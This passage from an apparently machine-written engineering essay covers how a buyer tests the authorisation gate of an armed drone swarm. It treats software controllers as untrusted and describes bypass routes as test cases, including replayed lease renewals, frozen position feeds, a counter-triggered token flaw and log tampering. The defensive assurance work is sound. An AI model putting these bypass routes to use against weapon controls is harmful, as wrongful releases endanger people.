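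Firing should also require at least two independent messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by the controller. The guide adds that the arm and fire messages should not both originate in the launching vehicle. Vehicle 12 doesn't meet this recommendation because its token covers both arming and engagement, which lets its onboard software issue both commands. The brigade could meet it by sending a separate signed arm message at 10:50. If the vehicle will be out of contact by then, the buyer has to accept a documented departure from the recommendation or keep the vehicle unarmed. Useful tests include sending "fire" before "arm" and sending vehicle 12 an arm message addressed to vehicle 11.

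Two messages don't guarantee a human decision, because the guide allows the controller to be software that a person has authorised. Another precept narrows that gap by recommending that weapons fire only with human consent or under criteria an operator set or verified beforehand. The guide also recommends an expiry time on any target an operator has confirmed.

### What a run without failures proves

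A clean set of tests is easy to overrate. If a gate wrongly allows a fraction *p* of invalid commands, the chance that it refuses all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, as a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
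| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Borghoff and colleagues give about 16 per cent for 20 clean runs because they use a two-sided interval. On either calculation, 20 refusals are far too few for a weapon. Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful release in 1,000 invalid commands, and a faulty task allocator could send that many in minutes.

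A bench can run 2,995 five-second tests in a little over four hours. The same number of flights, at two a day, would take four years. Most of the tests therefore belong on the bench, and flights can be used to check that the bench behaves like the real vehicle.

The tests must also vary, because sending the same command 2,995 times to a program that always answers it the same way is barely better than sending it once. Testers should draw the commands, positions, timings and faults from the range they expect in service. If the gate fails once, engineers should find the cause, fix it and restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different program. They should restart it after any other update to the gate for the same reason.

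These bounds apply to faults but not to attacks, because an adversary doesn't choose commands at random. Suppose a programming error makes the gate accept any token when a 16-bit counter reaches one value. With random counter values, 2,995 tests have only about a 4.5 per cent chance of finding the error. An enemy who has read the program can set the counter to that value and succeed on the first attempt. Evidence that the gate resists attack has to come from proofs and from people who try to break in.

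### Plotting permissions over time

A refusal test records the gate's decision at one moment, but permissions shrink and return during a mission. Oktenli recommends plotting permissions during an attack. The tester can plot what people have authorised and what the gate would allow on the same time axis, then look for times when the gate would allow more.

To plot when the gate is open, the tester sends an otherwise valid fire command every second and notes whether a pulse reaches the recorder. A 90-minute test requires 5,400 commands, so the test permission must allow at least that many uses, and testers have to check the use limit in a separate run. Sending one command per second would catch a 0.2-second opening only one time in five, so the gate should also record every change in its own state. Testers can weaken the radio link through a cable and feed the satellite receiver from a signal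 generator to avoid jamming anyone else.

The next table gives an invented run based on permission 0421, in which a ten-minute lease is the only limit on lost contact.

| Time | What the tester does | Have people authorised engagement? | Correct gate | Faulty gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:35 | Sends the last lease renewal | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 12:40 | Signs a revocation and blocks the message | No | Allows | Allows |
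| 12:45 | Lets the lease run out | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| 12:46 | Replays the 12:35 renewal | No | Refuses | Allows |
| 12:50 | Sends a new permission for classifier version 5 while version 4 is running | Not with version 4 | Refuses | Allows |
| 12:52 | Installs version 5 but keeps a label from version 4 | Not on the old label | Refuses | Allows |
| 12:54 | Has version 5 label the object again | Yes | Allows | Allows |
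| 12:56 | Freezes both position feeds at their last values | Yes | Refuses | Allows |

From 12:40 to 12:45, even the correct gate allows an attack that the brigade has cancelled. The buyer accepted this when he accepted leases, so he has to let the gate's line rise above the other, but he can require that it never stay there longer than the ten-minute lease.

At 12:56 the correct gate blocks an attack that people have authorised, because it can no longer determine the vehicle's position. The faulty gate relies on its last reading, and a test that only switched the feeds off might have missed this fault.

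To test recovery, which the table doesn't cover, Oktenli suggests checking whether pulsed interference makes the permission switch on and off repeatedly, and whether one brief interval without interference restores it. Testers should compare the results with the recovery rule in the signed permission.

Rollbacks also need a test. The manual lists reverting to earlier software or a safer mode among the capabilities testers should support in fielded systems. Returning from classifier version 5 to version 4 may be the right response to a fault, but the gate should block engagement until someone signs a permission for version 4.

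### Real circuits and real officers

The Guarded Swarms simulation had no real circuits, so it left physical faults untested. For a weapon gate, testers should cut each cable in turn, lower the supply voltage slowly, restart the gate in the middle of a command, and heat and shake it. The recorder on the firing line should detect no signal during any of these tests.

A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then gets full control of the mission computer, along with the gate's source code, an ordinary search token and everything else except the signing keys. If the team produces a pulse, the gate has failed. If it produces none in four weeks, the gate may be sound or the team may have lacked the skills to break it, and the buyer can't easily tell which. A second team with different skills would therefore reveal more than another four weeks with the same people.

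Test equipment can produce misleading results. When Borghoff and colleagues audited earlier recordings, they found that their test equipment had caused an incomplete run and some extreme delays, which they had first attributed to the timing of camera confirmations. In the main set of experiments, they repeated four of 224 attempts, and a program checked every run before it entered the analysis. A weapon trial needs similar rules for repeating and checking runs, written before it starts. Otherwise, a team under pressure can dismiss the one run that produced a pulse as an equipment fault.

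The officers who will approve attacks also have to take part, because the supervisor in the simulation was a script. If an officer rejects all 59 requests containing known errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share she misses is just under 5 per cent. At three minutes each, the requests take about three hours. But an officer who sees only bad requests will soon refuse everything, so the test has to include valid ones. If one request in ten is bad, she must examine 590, which takes nearly 30 hours over several shifts (illustrative figures).

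Some of those shifts should be busy. Borghoff and colleagues cite research by Hermanns and Teubner which found that time pressure makes people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly in complex tasks. An officer who does well on a quiet shift may do much worse when several requests arrive at once.

### A log that leads to a person

Suppose vehicle 12 fires at 10:55 and an investigator wants to know who permitted it. She starts with the release entry, which leads her to token 0418. The token carries the signatures of two brigade officers, and its first link shows where the brigade got its authority. A digest in the approval identifies the pictures the officers examined, so the brigade's computer must keep those pictures. The release entry should also identify any scout whose report prompted the request.

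The Guarded Swarms software keeps a record of this kind. Each task carries its history, so a reader can trace a command back through the supervisor's authorisation to the original sensor observations. Borghoff and colleagues don't describe any protection against tampering with that history. Since the messages in their forged-mission attack weren't authenticated, an attacker could presumably have forged the history too.

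Linking log entries by digest exposes a deletion from the middle, but someone who controls the gate can rewrite the whole log and recompute every digest. A changing key prevents this. The gate starts with a secret key *k*₀ and protects each entry with a message authentication code:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, entryᵢ), then *k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

After each entry, the gate replaces the key *k*ᵢ with its hash H(*k*ᵢ) and erases *k*ᵢ. A captor who extracts the current key can forge later entries but can't alter earlier ones. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method of this kind in the 1990s. Anyone who holds *k*₀ can forge the entire log, so it should be kept by an independent inspector rather than the brigade, whose officers may be under investigation.

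A captor can still cut off the end of the log. To expose that, the vehicle can attach the number and digest of its latest entry to each position report. The ground station then has a record of how long the log should be.

A one-way attack drone destroys its log when it hits the target, so it has to transmit the release entry first. A 200-byte entry takes 0.17 s at 9.6 kbit/s. The entry may be lost if an enemy is jamming the radio. A commander who permits such a drone to attack without contact therefore also accepts that the record may be incomplete.

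Faulty or hostile mission software can also fill the log with refused commands. For example, if the gate refused 1,000 commands a second and logged 200 bytes for each, the log would grow by a gigabyte in about 83 minutes. The gate should limit how often it accepts requests, and when the log is full, it should block engagement instead of overwriting old entries.

### The acceptance table

For the coastal swarm, a buyer can collect the evidence in one table, which serves as a short assurance case. The thresholds shown are illustrative, and the actual ones should be written into the contract before testing starts so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. If any row except the last fails, the buyer should reject the armed version but could still accept the aircraft for searching with the firing line removed. The maker should correct a failure in the last row before delivery because,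 although it isn't a wrongful release, crews who can't rely on the gate will look for a way round it.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token rules never create authority | Model check with at least two vehicles, lost messages and restarts | No sequence breaks the property | A resent copy of token 0418 restores a spent attack |
| The gate program follows the rules | Proof of the code, plus a million tokens sent to two separately written programs | Proof complete; every disagreement explained and corrected | One program reads an empty target list as "all" |
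| Every field matters | 24 single errors and 252 pairs | All refused for the right reason; valid control command allowed | Two wrong fields cancel out and the recorder shows a pulse |
| Ordinary faults don't fire the weapon | 2,995 varied invalid commands on the bench | No pulse | One pulse, whatever the log says |
| Hostile mission software can't fire it | Two red teams with full control of the mission computer | No pulse, and no route round the gate | A maintenance port reaches the firing line |
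| One approval allows one attack | Copies and retries sent to vehicles 11 and 12 while they are out of contact | One pulse in total | Each aircraft fires once |
| Permission ends on time and returns only by the signed rule | Plots under jamming, frozen data and software changes | No excess beyond the ten-minute lease; no early return | A replayed renewal restores engagement at 12:46 |
| Approvers examine what they sign | 59 known errors among 590 requests, some under time pressure | Each officer rejects all 59 | An officer approves an attack by a vehicle that doesn't exist |
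| An investigator can trace a shot | An outsider receives the records of a trial release, then an altered copy | Identifies both officers and their evidence within an hour, and detects the alteration | The trail stops at "task allocator" |
| Valid commands get through | 299 varied valid commands | All allowed | The gate refuses a permitted shot because its two position sources briefly disagree |
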